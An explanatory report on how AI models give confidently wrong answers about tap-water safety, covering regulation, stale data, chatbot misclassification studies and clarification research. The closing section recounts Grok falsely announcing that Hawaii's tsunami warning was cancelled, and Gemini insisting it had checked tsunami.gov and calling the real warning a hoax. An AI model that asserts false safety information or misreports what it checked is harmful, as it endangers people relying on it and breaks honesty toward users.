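# Automated assistants and public safety information: the risk of confidently wrong answers about drinking water and health

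## What an assistant must know to say that tap water is safe

People now ask assistants whether their tap water is safe to drink, and the reply is often a plain yes or no. In this report, an assistant is any system that answers questions in ordinary language, such as a chatbot, a voice assistant or an AI summary above search results. Most recent assistants run on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that produces answers by predicting likely words.

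A plain reply about whether tap water is safe can be wrong in two ways. False reassurance, or calling unsafe water safe, can make a family ill. A false alarm, or calling safe water unsafe, can lead them to buy bottled water they don't need. The same errors occur with other health facts, such as whether a blood test result is normal. Water shows the difficulty well because many different people and organizations hold the facts needed for a correct answer.

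In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits on contaminants, the states do most of the enforcing, and about 144,000 public water systems supply the water (EPA, *National Occurrence and Causes of Boil Water Advisories in the United States*, 2024). None of these bodies knows what pipes a particular home has.

### What the answer depends on

An assistant must first know who supplies the water. Over 43 million Americans, around 15 percent, drink from private wells, according to EPA's *Private Drinking Water Wells*, and neither federal law nor most state law regulates the quality of that water. Testing is up to the owner, and *About Drinking Water*, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, advises doing it at least once a year. *Quality of water from domestic wells in principal aquifers* (DeSimone, Hamilton and Gilliom, 2009) reported that 23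 percent of wells held at least one contaminant above a health benchmark, in data from 1991 to 2004. Whether a particular well is safe usually isn't known until someone has a sample tested. An assistant that tells a well owner "yes, US tap water meets strict standards" is citing standards that usually don't apply to private wells.

The safety of tap water also depends on the home's own pipes. Utilities monitor water on its way to the customer, but not after it enters the pipes on the property, according to CDC's *Water Quality and Your Health*. This matters most for lead, which gets into water when plumbing corrodes. The worst source is usually a lead service line, the pipe that connects a house to the water main. Older cities and homes built before 1986 are the most likely to have lead pipes. In homes without a lead service line, water can still pick up lead from brass taps or old solder.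 Two neighbours on the same main can therefore have quite different water. Nobody can see, taste or smell dissolved lead, and the only sure check is a test, which costs $20 to $100 according to EPA's *Basic Information about Lead in Drinking Water*.

Whether tap water is safe also depends on what is in it, who drinks it and how it is used. EPA limits more than 90 contaminants. Some contaminants, like norovirus, cause diarrhoea, while the gas radon can cause lung cancer over many years. Infants and young children get sick from bad water more easily than adults do, and CDC also lists pregnant women, people aged 65 and over and people with weak immune systems as more at risk. EPA estimates that a baby fed mostly on mixed formula can get 40 to 60 percent of its lead exposure from water. Showering in water with too much lead is generally fine because skin does not absorb the lead, so the same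 water can be safe for a shower but unsafe for a baby's bottle.

And it depends on the hour. A main can break at noon, and an answer that was right at breakfast is wrong by supper.

### Official sources and how often they change

The easiest official document for an assistant to find is probably the yearly water quality report, formally the Consumer Confidence Report, which each community water system must deliver by July 1. According to EPA's *Questions & Answers* (2024), it covers the previous calendar year and lists the source of the water, the contaminants detected and any rules broken. Someone who asks on June 30, 2026 may therefore get an answer drawn from the report on 2024, whose measurements are by then eighteen to nearly thirty months old. Such data are stale, meaning that they were correct when collected but no longer describe the present.

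From 2027, water systems that serve 10,000 people or more must deliver a report twice a year, but only those with a violation, a high lead result or new data on unregulated contaminants have to add a six-month update. The others deliver the first report again. A report that arrives in December may therefore contain no data newer than the previous December, and an assistant that dates the data by the date on the file will overestimate how recent they are.

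Legal limits change even more slowly. EPA must review each one every six years, and a new limit normally takes effect three years after EPA finalizes it, with up to two more years for water systems that have to build something to comply.

At the other extreme are the warnings. A utility must tell customers within 24 hours about an immediate health risk; for lesser problems it has 30 days or a year. The urgent warnings come in three kinds, which CDC's *Drinking Water Advisories* describe:

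- A boil-water notice is an official instruction to boil tap water before use because it is, or may be, contaminated with germs. A full rolling boil for one minute is enough, or three minutes above 6,500 feet. Water from a household filter needs boiling too.
- A do-not-drink advisory usually concerns chemicals or toxins. People should use bottled water for drinking, cooking, brushing teeth and mixing formula, and the advisory itself may say what to do about bathing.
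- A do-not-use advisory, which is rare, means that any contact with the water could be dangerous, including contact with skin, lungs or eyes.

Boiling kills germs but does not remove lead, a metal that stays in the pot as some of the water evaporates. CDC also warns that boiling will not make water containing harmful chemicals or toxins safe. Advice to boil the water is therefore good under one kind of advisory but falsely reassuring under the other two. An assistant that has been told only that there is a water warning in the user's town has enough information only to advise reading the warning.

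A boil-water notice may be hard to find. Cook, Marston and Cohen (2026) point out in *Toward a National Database of Boil Water Advisories in the United States* that the country has no central database of these notices. They are trying to build one by collecting web pages and using language models to extract the place, cause and duration. States don't have to report notices to EPA, and they use different names for them, including "advisory", "alert" and "order". The Environmental Policy Innovation Center's *Is the Juice Worth the Squeeze?*, an account of one non-profit group's attempt to gather the notices, counted 13 states that publish them in an accessible form. Only 8 of those states noted when a notice was lifted, and an assistant can't report that a notice has ended if no one has published that information.

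### Why a legal limit is not a promise of no risk

Even with a recent and correct measurement, the assistant needs a standard to compare it with, and there are at least two. One is a health goal, the level at which EPA expects no harm to anyone, with a margin of safety. The other is the enforceable limit, which EPA sets as close to the goal as is feasible, taking cost into account. Sometimes the two are far apart. The goal is zero for germs that threaten health, because swallowing a single one may cause illness, and for chemicals that may cause cancer and have no known safe dose.

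For other chemicals EPA calculates the goal. It starts from a reference dose, the daily amount per kilogram of body weight that should do no harm over a lifetime, multiplies by body weight, divides by the amount of water drunk per day, and then multiplies by the share of a person's exposure that comes from water. With invented figures, a dose of 0.01 milligrams per kilogram, a 70-kilogram adult who drinks 2 litres and a share of 20 percent:

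0.01 × 70 ÷ 2 × 0.2 = 0.07 milligrams per litre

For a 5-kilogram baby who takes 0.8 litres of formula, the same calculation gives 0.0125, less than a fifth as much. This shows why "within limits" and "fine for my newborn" are separate claims. It doesn't mean that water at the limit harms babies, since EPA considers infants when it sets goals and the reference dose already includes safety factors for sensitive groups.

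EPA's health goal for lead is zero, but it sets no ordinary limit because so much of the lead comes from customers' own plumbing. Instead, water systems must make the water less corrosive and sample taps at homes likely to have lead, and they must do more if over 10 percent of samples exceed an "action level" of 15 parts per billion. If a utility samples 100 homes and only ten exceed that level, each at 40 parts per billion, those further steps are not required. A resident of one of those ten homes could ask whether the town's water meets the lead rule, be told truthfully that it does, and keep mixing formula with water from that tap. CDC recommends that pregnant women and families with young children use bottled or properly filtered water if their water is above 15 parts per billion. *Lead in drinking water*, from the state of Massachusetts, repeats this advice.

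The limits can change while the water stays the same. A 2024 rule lowers the lead action level to 10 parts per billion, according to *Lead Copper Rule Improvements Update*, a summary by the consultancy ALL4. A tap at 12 parts per billion is below the earlier level but above the new one. A utility association's challenge to the rule was due in federal court on September 30, 2026, according to *Groups Head to Court to Defend Lead Pipe Rule* (2026) by NRDC, an environmental group that is defending the rule.

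EPA is also revising its rules for PFAS, a family of very durable industrial chemicals. National Law Review's *PFAS Drinking Water Rule Not Vacated (Yet)* (2026) reports a limit of 4 parts per trillion for the two best-known, PFOA and PFOS. Water systems were to comply by 2029. According to the timeline in Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water*, EPA proposed in May 2026 to give them until 2031 and to drop the limits on four other PFAS, and a court heard a challenge to the whole rule in September. Water with 6 parts per trillion of PFOA is above the limit but, for now, breaks no rule. An assistant trained on text from several of these years could give any of these limits or deadlines with equal confidence.

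### The steps from question to answer

To say that tap water is safe, an assistant must understand the question, identify the location, find data, compare the data with a rule, and word the answer. Each of these five steps has its own typical error.

The question "is the water OK?" is easy to misread because it is so short. The person asking may have heard about a boil-water notice, noticed a smell, or just brought a baby home. Many older chatbots use intent classification, sorting each question into one of a fixed set of categories, each with its own response. If the chatbot picks the wrong category, the user gets an accurate answer to a different question.

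An assistant must know which water system supplies the user's home, and a town name or postcode doesn't settle that. EPA (2026) gives the example of the Twin Cities region of Minnesota, where municipal systems sit alongside ones for homeowner associations and mobile home parks. EPA has a national map of service areas, but it estimated about 40 percent of the community-system boundaries from data such as building footprints, and EPA's *Public Water System Service Areas* warns that modelled boundaries often differ from the real ones. The boundaries supplied by states and utilities cover over 80 percent of people on public water, so the estimated ones must belong mostly to small systems. Small systems may also receive most of the notices. In Canada, 89 percent of boil-water notices in 2023 went to systems serving 500 people or fewer, according to Environment and Climate Change Canada's *Boil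 water advisories* (2025), though the data cover less than half of the population. Identifying the right utility may still not be enough, because about half of the Canadian notices come from broken mains or planned maintenance, and these often affect only part of a town.

An assistant can be misled by an old report or, less obviously, by a search that finds no notice. There may be no notice, but it's also possible that the state publishes no list, or that the utility posted the notice on a social media page the search didn't reach. The assistant can vouch only that it found no notice, which a user could easily misread as saying that there is none.

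An assistant can make the wrong comparison by using the legal limit instead of the health goal, last year's limit instead of the current one, or a system-wide figure for a single tap. Even when the comparison is right, the wording can make the answer misleading. "Your utility reported no violations in 2025" is a dated fact that can be checked. "Your water is safe" reads better but leaves out the date, the source, and which house and person the claim applies to.

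These errors compound. If each of the five steps were right 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, all five would be right only about 77 percent of the time (0.95⁵).

### Why 99.8 percent accuracy can be worthless

Suppose that 1 household in 500 is under a boil-water notice on a given day. The number is hypothetical, but the danger in safety questions is usually rare. Among 10,000 households, an assistant that tells everyone their water is safe without looking anything up would be right for 9,980, an accuracy of 99.8 percent, but it would be wrong for all 20 households under a notice.

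Two other measures reveal this. Recall is the share of cases truly in a category that the system recognises. Precision is the share of cases the system puts in a category that truly belong there. The assistant that always says yes never puts anyone in the category "under a notice", so its recall for that category is zero and its precision is undefined.

Compare an assistant that does look for notices. Say it finds 18 of the 20, and wrongly warns 1 percent of the unaffected households, which is about 100. Its recall is 90 percent. Its precision is 18 out of 118, or about 15 percent, so most of the people it warns are fine. And its accuracy is 99.0 percent, lower than that of the assistant that does nothing. Anyone choosing between the two on accuracy would pick the useless one. (Measuring recall on something this rare also takes a lot of test cases.)

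### When to say "safe"

Whether 100 false alarms are a fair price for 18 caught dangers depends on how bad each error is. Let *p* be the chance that the water is dangerous, given everything the assistant has found out. Let *H* be the harm of false reassurance and *A* the cost of a false alarm. Saying "safe" carries an expected harm of *p* × *H*. Saying "unsafe" carries an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *A*. So the assistant should say "safe" only if

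*p* × *H* < (1 − *p*) × *A*

which is the same as *p* < *A* ÷ (*A* + *H*). If false reassurance is 500 times as bad as a false alarm, so that *H* = 500*A*, the limit is *p* = 1/501, or about 0.2 percent.

In the example, an assistant that knows nothing about a household except the general odds has *p* = 1/500. That is just over the limit. The "yes" that is right 499 times in 500 is still the wrong thing to say, if only barely. For a household where the second assistant has looked and found nothing, the chance of a missed notice drops to 2 in 9,882, or 1 in 4,941, far below the limit. Counting up the whole 10,000, with *H* = 500*A*:

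| Assistant | Notices missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "safe" | 20 | 0 | 99.8% | 10,000*A* |
| Always says "unsafe" | 0 | 9,980 | 0.2% | 9,980*A* |
| Looks for notices | 2 | 100 | 99.0% | 1,100*A* |

The two assistants that look nothing up are about equally bad, which is what one would expect so close to the limit.

Under the rule, the limit also depends on who will drink the water. If the water is for a newborn and false reassurance is 5,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the limit falls to 1/5,001, and the search that was good enough for a healthy adult narrowly fails to meet it.

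The value of *p* must account for every danger that the word "safe" rules out, including lead in the pipes. A search for notices does not change the chance of lead, so an assistant that has checked only for notices can report what it found about them but cannot say that the water is safe.

A notice isn't proof of contamination, either. EPA found that most US notices in 2021 followed main breaks, repairs or lost pressure, and that utilities issued most of those as a precaution while they took samples. In the Canadian data for 2023, 87 percent of notices followed equipment or process problems, and only 2 percent followed the detection of *E. coli*, a bacterium that indicates faecal contamination. The water is therefore probably fine, but the risk is still too high for an assistant to call it safe. Even if the chance of danger were only 2 percent, a crude estimate that is likely too low, it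 would be ten times the limit of 1/501.

Besides saying that the water is safe or unsafe, an assistant can abstain when the evidence is too weak, either by declining to answer or by sending the user to an official source. For someone near a phone during office hours, checking with that source takes a few minutes. Abstaining makes sense whenever the delay would do less harm than either guess.

### What false alarms cost

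Even though *H* is much larger than *A*, warning people at the slightest doubt is a problem, because *A* becomes large when added up over thousands of people. Before officials issue an advisory, they too may weigh the health risk against costs such as businesses having to boil or buy water. The size of these costs is not well established. The Water Research Foundation's *Identifying the Gaps in Understanding the Benefits and Costs* (2014) was a project on what nobody had properly measured about boil-water notices. The figure of 500 above is an illustration and does not come from a study.

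Part of the harm is distrust of good tap water. *U.S. survey gauges public perceptions of tap water* (2024), from the American Water Works Association (AWWA), reports that 72 percent of 2,010 adults on utility water polled in 2024 regarded the water in their home as safe. Ratings were lower among Black and Hispanic respondents and people who struggled to pay their water bills. AWWA represents utilities and wants people to trust tap water, so its polls should be read with that in mind.

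AWWA's *Addressing public distrust in tap water* (2026) describes five focus groups in Des Moines, Iowa. Many participants who drank bottled water believed it was safer because they were unsure what was in the tap water, and some seemed to judge safety by taste. Participants rarely heard from the utility unless something was wrong. Many had never seen its yearly report, and many of those who then read it found it unclear or overwhelming. These people have the most to gain from an assistant that could explain the report. But if the assistant wrongly told them the water was unsafe, it would confirm what they already suspected, and a household that gives up on tap water keeps paying for bottled water every week, long after the false alarm.

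## The Cape Town water chatbot of 2018 and misclassified questions

An assistant with perfect water data can still mislead someone if it misclassifies the question. *Water quality information dissemination at real-time in South Africa using language modelling* (Lourens, Patra and colleagues, 2018) describes a chatbot for Cape Town and gives enough detail about its mistakes to work out which categories most of the misclassified questions were put in. The chatbot was meant to let people with cheap smartphones ask whether tap water was available and drinkable, and whether the sea was clean. The prototype is small and has been overtaken by newer software, but current assistants still make some of the same mistakes.

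### How the prototype answered a question

The team used Rasa, a free toolkit for building chatbots. When someone types "is it safe to drink water in Cape Town", the program converts the sentence into numbers and uses them to assign it to a category, a step called intent classification. The right category for this question is drinking-water quality; the others are beach quality, water availability, greetings and goodbyes. The program also picks out the place name and stores it. Another component, which the team trained on sample conversations called stories, then chooses the next action based on the category and the conversation so far. In this case it looks up the place in locally stored data and prints the fixed reply "It is safe to drink the water."

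The demonstration had two places. Cape Town had safe water and "Escape Town", which the team made up, did not. The chatbot gave the right reply for each, so its parts worked together: it recognised the question, kept hold of the place and found the matching entry. This is no evidence about the water in Cape Town, because the team had supplied that answer beforehand. (A voice version might have struggled even here, since "Is Cape Town water safe?" and "Escape Town water safe?" sound almost the same.)

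The design called for live information from South Africa's water department, a conservation society and CyanoLakes, an online service that monitors and maps water for health authorities. Not all of them let programs fetch their data, so the team tested with stored extracts. "Real-time" in the paper's title therefore described a goal. The chatbot would have kept reporting that Cape Town's water was safe to drink until someone edited the file, even if the water had become unsafe.

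### Half of the water questions

Lourens and colleagues tested the chatbot on 236 items and reported an average recall of 85 percent and an average precision of 92 percent. These averages overstate its performance because the correct action in 118 of the items was "listen", which means waiting for the user's next message. The chatbot got all of these right. It listens after every reply, which would explain why there are exactly as many listens as replies. Without the listens, recall falls to 82 out of 118, or 69 percent. Of the remaining 118 items, 52 were greetings and goodbyes, nearly all of which the chatbot recognised.

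That leaves 66 questions about water. Multiplying the number of items in each category by the published recall gives the number recognised:

| Correct action | Items | Recognised | Missed | Given wrongly (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listen | 118 | 118 | 0 | 0 |
| Greeting | 34 | 31 | 3 | 11 |
| Goodbye | 18 | 18 | 0 | 5 |
| Beach quality | 25 | 12 | 13 | 3 |
| Water availability | 22 | 12 | 10 | 0 |
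| Drinking-water quality | 19 | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Fallback | 0 | – | – | 17 |
| Total | 236 | 200 | 36 | 36 |

The chatbot recognised 33 of the 66 water questions, or half. It recognised 9 of 19 drinking water questions, but with such a small sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27 to 68 percent.

The last column is inferred from the precision figures. Precision for greetings was 0.74, and 31 greetings were correct, so the chatbot must have given about 31 ÷ 0.74 = 42 greetings, 11 of them to people who had said something else. The same calculation gives 5 wrong goodbyes and 3 wrong beach replies. These account for 19 of the 36 errors, and the other 17 presumably went to the fallback, the response a system gives when it cannot tell what the user asked. The published figures are rounded to two decimals, but with counts this small only one whole number fits each of them.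 The original table has a row for the fallback although no test item called for it, which makes sense if the chatbot used it anyway.

An early version tended to say goodbye when someone asked it a question. The team added more stories, corrected the chatbot during live conversations and retrained it, and considered such problems mostly solved. The five wrong goodbyes come from the retrained version. These changes raised average recall from 83 to 85 percent, or about four more items out of 236, but lowered precision from 93 to 92 percent. A different language-processing method from the same toolkit gave identical results, which suggests that the weak point was the training conversations and not the method.

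### Which misreadings are dangerous

Most of the 36 errors were probably harmless, because the user could see them. Nobody who asks about drinking water would take "Hello", a goodbye or "I didn't understand" to mean that the water is safe. People rephrase the question, or they give up and ask someone else. On this view, 33 of the errors were a nuisance and only the three wrong beach replies could have misled anyone. In an emergency, though, the lost minutes matter, and some of those who give up will just drink the water.

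The table doesn't show which questions got those three replies. Depending on how many of the questions were about drinking water, between zero and three of the 19 people who asked about it (at most about one in six) got an answer about the sea instead.

A visitor in Muizenberg, a Cape Town suburb with a popular beach, might ask the chatbot whether the water there is all right, meaning the tap water. If the chatbot answered about the sea, it could have accurate data and correctly reply that water quality is good. But water can be fit for swimming and still contain more germs than anyone should drink, so the visitor would be falsely reassured about the tap water.

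Whether the visitor can catch the mistake depends on the wording of the reply. "The sea at Muizenberg is clean enough for swimming" obviously answers some other question, but "Water quality is good" could be about anything. Repeating the purpose and the place in every reply is easy and makes many dangerous misreadings visible. The prototype's drinking reply includes the words "to drink" but not the name of the town.

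The opposite mistake, telling someone who asked about a beach that the water is safe to drink, never occurred in the test. Precision for the drinking reply was 1.00, but the chatbot gave that reply only nine times. A chatbot whose drinking replies were wrong 28 percent of the time would still get nine in a row right about one time in twenty.

Designers can also trade one kind of error for another. A classifier typically gives each category a score, and the system uses the fallback if the best score is below some threshold. Raising the threshold stops some of the wrong replies, but it lowers recall because more genuine questions end in "I didn't understand", so a designer judged on average recall has an incentive to lower the threshold instead. If one false reassurance is as bad as 500 false alarms, the illustrative figure used earlier, and a fallback harms the user less than a false alarm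 does, then preventing one dangerous reply would be worth several hundred extra fallbacks.

The test included no questions that the chatbot should have declined to answer. For example, "is there lead in my pipes?" fits none of the five categories, and the nearest one leads to the answer "It is safe to drink the water." The test therefore did not measure how often the chatbot would have answered such questions from the wrong category.

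### Water Advisor and the missing measurement

*Water Advisor* (Ellis, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) describes a prototype assistant, built by a group at IBM, that combines a chat window with a map. The purpose of a question determines which comparison the program makes, whereas the Cape Town chatbot attached a fixed reply to each purpose.

A user might type "I want to drink water in Flint", the city in Michigan known for its lead crisis. The program uses the word "drink" to select the relevant parameters, which are measurable properties such as lead content or acidity. It then finds the legal limit for each one, compares samples from Flint with those limits, and colours dots on the map green for safe or red for unsafe. A panel beside the map highlights the regulations it applied. If Michigan has no limit for a parameter, as with copper, the program uses EPA's. Someone who wants to fish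 can get a different result from the same sample, because other parameters and limits apply.

The program also needs rules for whether a high or low reading is bad. Ellis and colleagues distinguish four types of parameter. Water is better with fewer faecal bacteria and more dissolved oxygen. Its acidity, measured as pH, has to stay within a range. Temperature has no general limit, so what is acceptable depends on the circumstances.

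The Flint samples had readings for lead and copper but not for pH or dissolved oxygen, and the team called it an open research question what to advise when data are missing. They settled for a broad disclaimer but acknowledged that a specific warning about the missing data would be better for users. More generally, *On Chatbots Exhibiting Goal-Directed Autonomy in Dynamic Environments* (Srivastava, 2018) notes that the number of parameters with data varies widely from place to place and over time.

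A later paper, *Decision-support for the Masses by Enabling Conversations with Open Data* (Srivastava, 2019), lists "assuming defaults for missing values" among the things a chatbot can do when it queries a database. It adds that the chatbot may also decline to answer. The choice between these two matters a great deal when the question is about safety.

Suppose a laboratory reports on one kitchen tap in Flint. Lead is 4 parts per billion, under the action level of 15. Copper is 0.3 milligrams per litre, under the action level of 1.3. Nobody tested for *E. coli*, so that field is blank. The user wants to drink the water, and the program could treat the blank in several ways:

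| Treatment of the blank | Result for this tap |
|---|---|
| Ignore it and look for any measured value over its limit | Green |
| Store it as zero | Green |
| Count it as a failure | Red |
| Keep it as "unknown" | No verdict |

The first two produce false reassurance if the water contains *E. coli*, and they are also the easiest to program. Storing blanks as zero is especially risky because the effect depends on the parameter. A zero would hide any bacteria in the water, but it would falsely indicate a complete lack of dissolved oxygen or, for pH, a strong acid coming out of the tap. Counting every blank as a failure is cautious, but it would show much of the map as failing just because paperwork was missing.

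Under this rule, the tap is unsafe if any measurement fails, safe only if every required measurement passes, and otherwise unknown. A map with only red and green dots cannot show taps whose safety is unknown.

The limit from the previous section leads to the same answer. Without a test for germs, the chance of contamination is the same as before anyone took a sample. If 1 tap in 200 in the area contains *E. coli*, the chance for this tap is still about 0.5 percent, more than twice the 0.2 percent at which the assistant should stop saying "safe". The good results for lead and copper hardly change that, since metals and germs usually get into water by different routes. The assistant can truthfully report that lead and copper were below their action levels on the day of the sample and that nobody tested for germs.

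But if the strict rule had required pH and dissolved oxygen, Water Advisor could not have shown a single green dot for drinking in Flint. Someone has to decide which missing measurements should block the verdict. Dissolved oxygen matters more to fish than to people, so it could probably come off the list of required measurements for drinking, but *E. coli* couldn't. pH is harder to classify because it affects how fast pipes corrode. A missing pH value matters little for a glass already tested for lead, but it makes next month's lead level less certain. I would not leave this list to a programmer's defaults, still less to a language model that invents a new one for each user.

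Srivastava also proposed software that would automatically build a chatbot from any public data set. The paper's first example is a chatbot that tells people whether a place's water is safe to drink, but the paper later lists water among the complicated cases that such software should leave to specialists. People now do something similar when they paste a spreadsheet of water test results into a chatbot and ask whether they should worry.

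### What language models changed

A language model doesn't need training on a fixed list of categories. A developer can describe the categories in plain words, or do without them. In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic, only a list of category names. They compared it mainly with RoBERTa, an older model that they trained on thousands of labelled examples. On questions about flights, a narrow subject with plenty of examples, RoBERTa scored 95.9 percent and Haiku 84.1 percent. On a collection with 150 varied categories, the two were level.

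The language model was much better at identifying questions that belonged to no category, like the one about lead pipes. It caught 85.6 percent of 1,000 such questions, while the trained classifier caught 58.1 percent. But it also wrongly rejected more of the 4,500 questions that did belong to a category: roughly 160, the published scores imply, compared with about 11 for the classifier. For questions about water safety, the better detection seems worth the extra rejections.

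Rodrigues and Vas then tested both systems on 75 categories that the classifier had never seen. The classifier scored zero because it can only give labels it has learned, while the language model stayed at about 94 percent. This difference would matter to a utility that wants to add a category for boil-water notices on the day a main breaks.

Most people, however, ask a general-purpose chatbot, which has no list of categories and usually no fallback message such as "I didn't understand". If a question is vague, the chatbot fills in the missing details and gives a fluent answer to the resulting question.

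Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, examined 5,000 real questions to a commercial assistant and found that over half lacked critical information. They also removed details from 250 complete requests to see whether models would ask for the missing information. On the vaguest versions, GPT-5.4 asked a question back in 10.8 percent of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 8.4 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 3.6 percent. Their makers have since released newer models, but larger models were not consistently better in this test.

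Telling a model to ask more questions works, but only crudely. With such an instruction, Qwen3.5-27B, a model with downloadable weights, asked for clarification on 47 percent of the vaguest requests, up from 2 percent, but also on 43 percent of the requests that were already complete. Special training did far better, with clarification sought on 91 percent of the vaguest requests and 5 percent of the complete ones. The users in this experiment were simulated and always cooperative, so real conversations would probably go less smoothly.

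Models can often tell that a question is vague. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) had ten older models judge whether questions were ambiguous, and most spotted a majority of the ambiguous ones, though they also flagged many clear ones. When the task was to answer the same questions, the models nearly always did so without asking for clarification. Even those that asked most often did so for only about 5 percent of the ambiguous questions. When given relevant Wikipedia passages, the models asked even less often. This is a concern for any water assistant that works from documents, because a page about a water system gives the model an answer without making it any more likely that the user lives there.

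There is some evidence that the setup matters. In *PSEBench* (2026), a test in which models sort patient safety incidents, the models could ask for missing facts. The strongest models asked roughly one question for each case with a gap, as they should. Models specialised in medicine almost never asked.

### Wrong place, wrong purpose

In *Location, Location, Generation*, Chen and Koudas (2026) put 300 questions that named no place to small versions of ChatGPT and Gemini through their developer interfaces. When ChatGPT had no location for the user, it asked for a ZIP code or city on 63 percent of the questions that contained a phrase like "near me". It asked far less often in the other experiments, probably because "near me" makes it obvious that the location is missing. "Is the tap water safe?" contains no such hint. When ChatGPT searched without a location, it answered as if the user were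 somewhere in the United States. Gemini used only the country of the network connection, which is not much help for a question about tap water. It returned the same sources for New York and Los Angeles, apart from random variation.

A user who names a town may still not have identified it. *Do We Still Need Gazetteers in the Era of LLMs?* (Horde-Vo, Duckham and He, 2026) gives the example of Sydney, which could be in Australia or Canada. Some systems choose the largest place with that name. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) reports that, in software for local news, ChatGPT alone identified a place as Henderson, North Carolina, but a version with this rule changed it to Henderson, Nevada, which has 330,000 people. In a water assistant, this rule would be right for most users but would always misplace people in the smaller town. The Canadian figures suggest that most boil-water notices also occur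 in small systems.

An assistant can just as easily miss the purpose of a question. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied research agents, which run many web searches and write long reports with citations. When a detail such as the period, place or population was removed from a question, the reports met the original need less well, but the citations the researchers could check supported the text about as well as before. Most often the agents gave no sign of noticing that the detail was missing. A parent who asks about tap water without mentioning their newborn could therefore get a well-sourced answer about adults.

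It would be unfair to blame the parent, because people often don't know which details matter, as *What's Up, Doc?* (2025) found in real conversations about health. One user asked how to lower a laboratory value and only later mentioned that a clinician thought the cause was genetic and nothing could be done about it. Models also seem to overlook missing details. Su and Cardie compared models' reasons for calling a question ambiguous with human ones and found that the models pointed too often to shared names and too rarely to missing scope. For a question about water, scope would include whether the user means the house or the whole town.

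In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) had 130 people discuss their own health questions with two chatbots, an ordinary one and one that Google had tuned to ask for context. Without knowing which was which, participants rated the one that asked as more helpful and more relevant. This may ease any worry among developers that questions will annoy people. However, Google's researchers were testing Google's own models, and the ratings measure satisfaction, not whether the answers were correct.

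If an assistant does answer without asking, *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) recommends that it begin by stating which country's rules it has assumed. This gives the user a chance to object. Someone in North Carolina who reads "Assuming you live in Henderson, Nevada" knows to ask again. Stating the assumption doesn't correct a bad guess, however. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, reports with stated assumptions usually lost more quality than those whose agents had noticed nothing unclear, perhaps because the agents stated assumptions mainly when the question was especially unclear.

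## Safety answers that go out of date: a tsunami warning and two boil-water notices

An assistant that understands a question and knows exactly where the user lives can still give a wrong answer if its information is out of date. Warnings go out of date especially quickly, because they can start, change and end within a day. The clearest documented errors concern a tsunami, a series of long ocean waves, in this case caused by an undersea earthquake. The official bulletins give the time to the minute, so anyone can check whether an assistant's claim was true when it was made.

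### The tsunami warning of July 29, 2025

A magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck off Kamchatka, in Russia's far east, at 1.25pm Hawaii time. The times below come from the bulletins of the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center (2025), a US government office in Honolulu, and from a timeline by its director, McCreery, in *PTWC Response as a US TWC*. The centre uses three levels of alert. A watch means the centre is still investigating the danger, a warning means urgent action is needed to protect lives, and an advisory covers strong currents and other hazards in the water and near the shore.

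| Hawaii time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1.33pm | The centre issues a watch |
| 2.43pm | It raises the watch to a warning |
| 3.23pm | Cancellation, according to Grok (there was none) |
| 3.51pm | A bulletin confirms that the warning continues |
| 7.10pm | Waves begin to reach Hawaii |
| 8.09pm | The sea at Kahului, Maui, peaks at 1.74 metres above normal |
| 10.38pm | The centre lowers the warning to an advisory |
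| 8.58am, July 30 | It cancels the advisory |

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers people who tag it in posts on the social media site X. According to The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information*, a reprint of a report by the San Francisco news site SFGate, Grok repeatedly told users that the centre had cancelled Hawaii's warning. One post said the centre had cancelled it at 3.23pm because data "showed no significant waves", and added that "No impacts occurred – Hawaii is safe."

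At 3.23pm the first wave was almost four hours away, so nobody could have known there would be no impacts. The centre confirmed the warning in six more bulletins, the last at 9.27pm. SFGate dates the post to Tuesday evening without an exact time, but the claim was false all evening because the only cancellation came on Wednesday morning.

Four minutes after that post, Grok correctly told another user that evacuations were "ongoing" and that warnings were active for Hawaii and parts of Alaska. Two people in the same place could have received opposite advice from it within minutes.

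Social media users reported similar mistakes in Google's AI Overviews, the AI summaries above its search results. One critic, who had added "+ai" to the search to get a summary, called it "dangerously wrong". A Google spokesperson replied that Search "quickly and automatically updates based on fresh web content" and now showed a dedicated alert for the event. The updates and alert may have helped people who searched later, but the spokesperson did not explain the summaries users had complained about. In a May document, Google had promised "an even higher bar" for the sources behind answers to high-stakes searches.

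A longer record of an error by Gemini, Google's chatbot, comes from one person's account in a forum thread called *I'm in an argument with my A.I. engine about the tsunami warning*. The user, who had a paid subscription, quotes Gemini as confirming "with the highest possible certainty" that no warning was active. Gemini claimed to have just checked tsunami.gov, the government's website, and quoted the banner at the top of the page. When the user described the real bulletin, Gemini called it probably a test and later a hoax. After about an hour it wrote that the warning had been real, but when the user asked why it had been wrong, it called the warning a hoax again. In the same thread, the free version of Gemini described the earthquake and the warnings correctly.

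The danger passed without major damage, and The Star does not mention anyone who stayed on the shore because of a chatbot.

### Documented causes and guesses

X did not respond to SFGate's request for comment. Grok replied "We'll improve accuracy" to one of the people who complained, without explaining what went wrong. Most accounts of the cause are therefore guesses.

Grok cited its sources incorrectly. It answered correctly four minutes later, so it must have had access to current information at about that time, and a complete lack of recent news cannot explain the error.

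Grok may have used an old page announcing that an earlier warning had ended, though nobody has identified such a page. These announcements stay online, and their wording is similar.

Grok may also have mixed up places or time zones, which would have been easy because the centre was sending out several series of bulletins at once, each with its own numbering. Hawaii's message number 2 is marked 2.17pm on Tuesday. The international series, which begins with the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center's *Tsunami Message Number 1* (2025), also has a message number 2, sent a minute earlier but marked 0016 on Wednesday because it uses UTC rather than Hawaii time. Later that night, the centre cancelled Guam's alert 74 seconds after lowering Hawaii's to an advisory.

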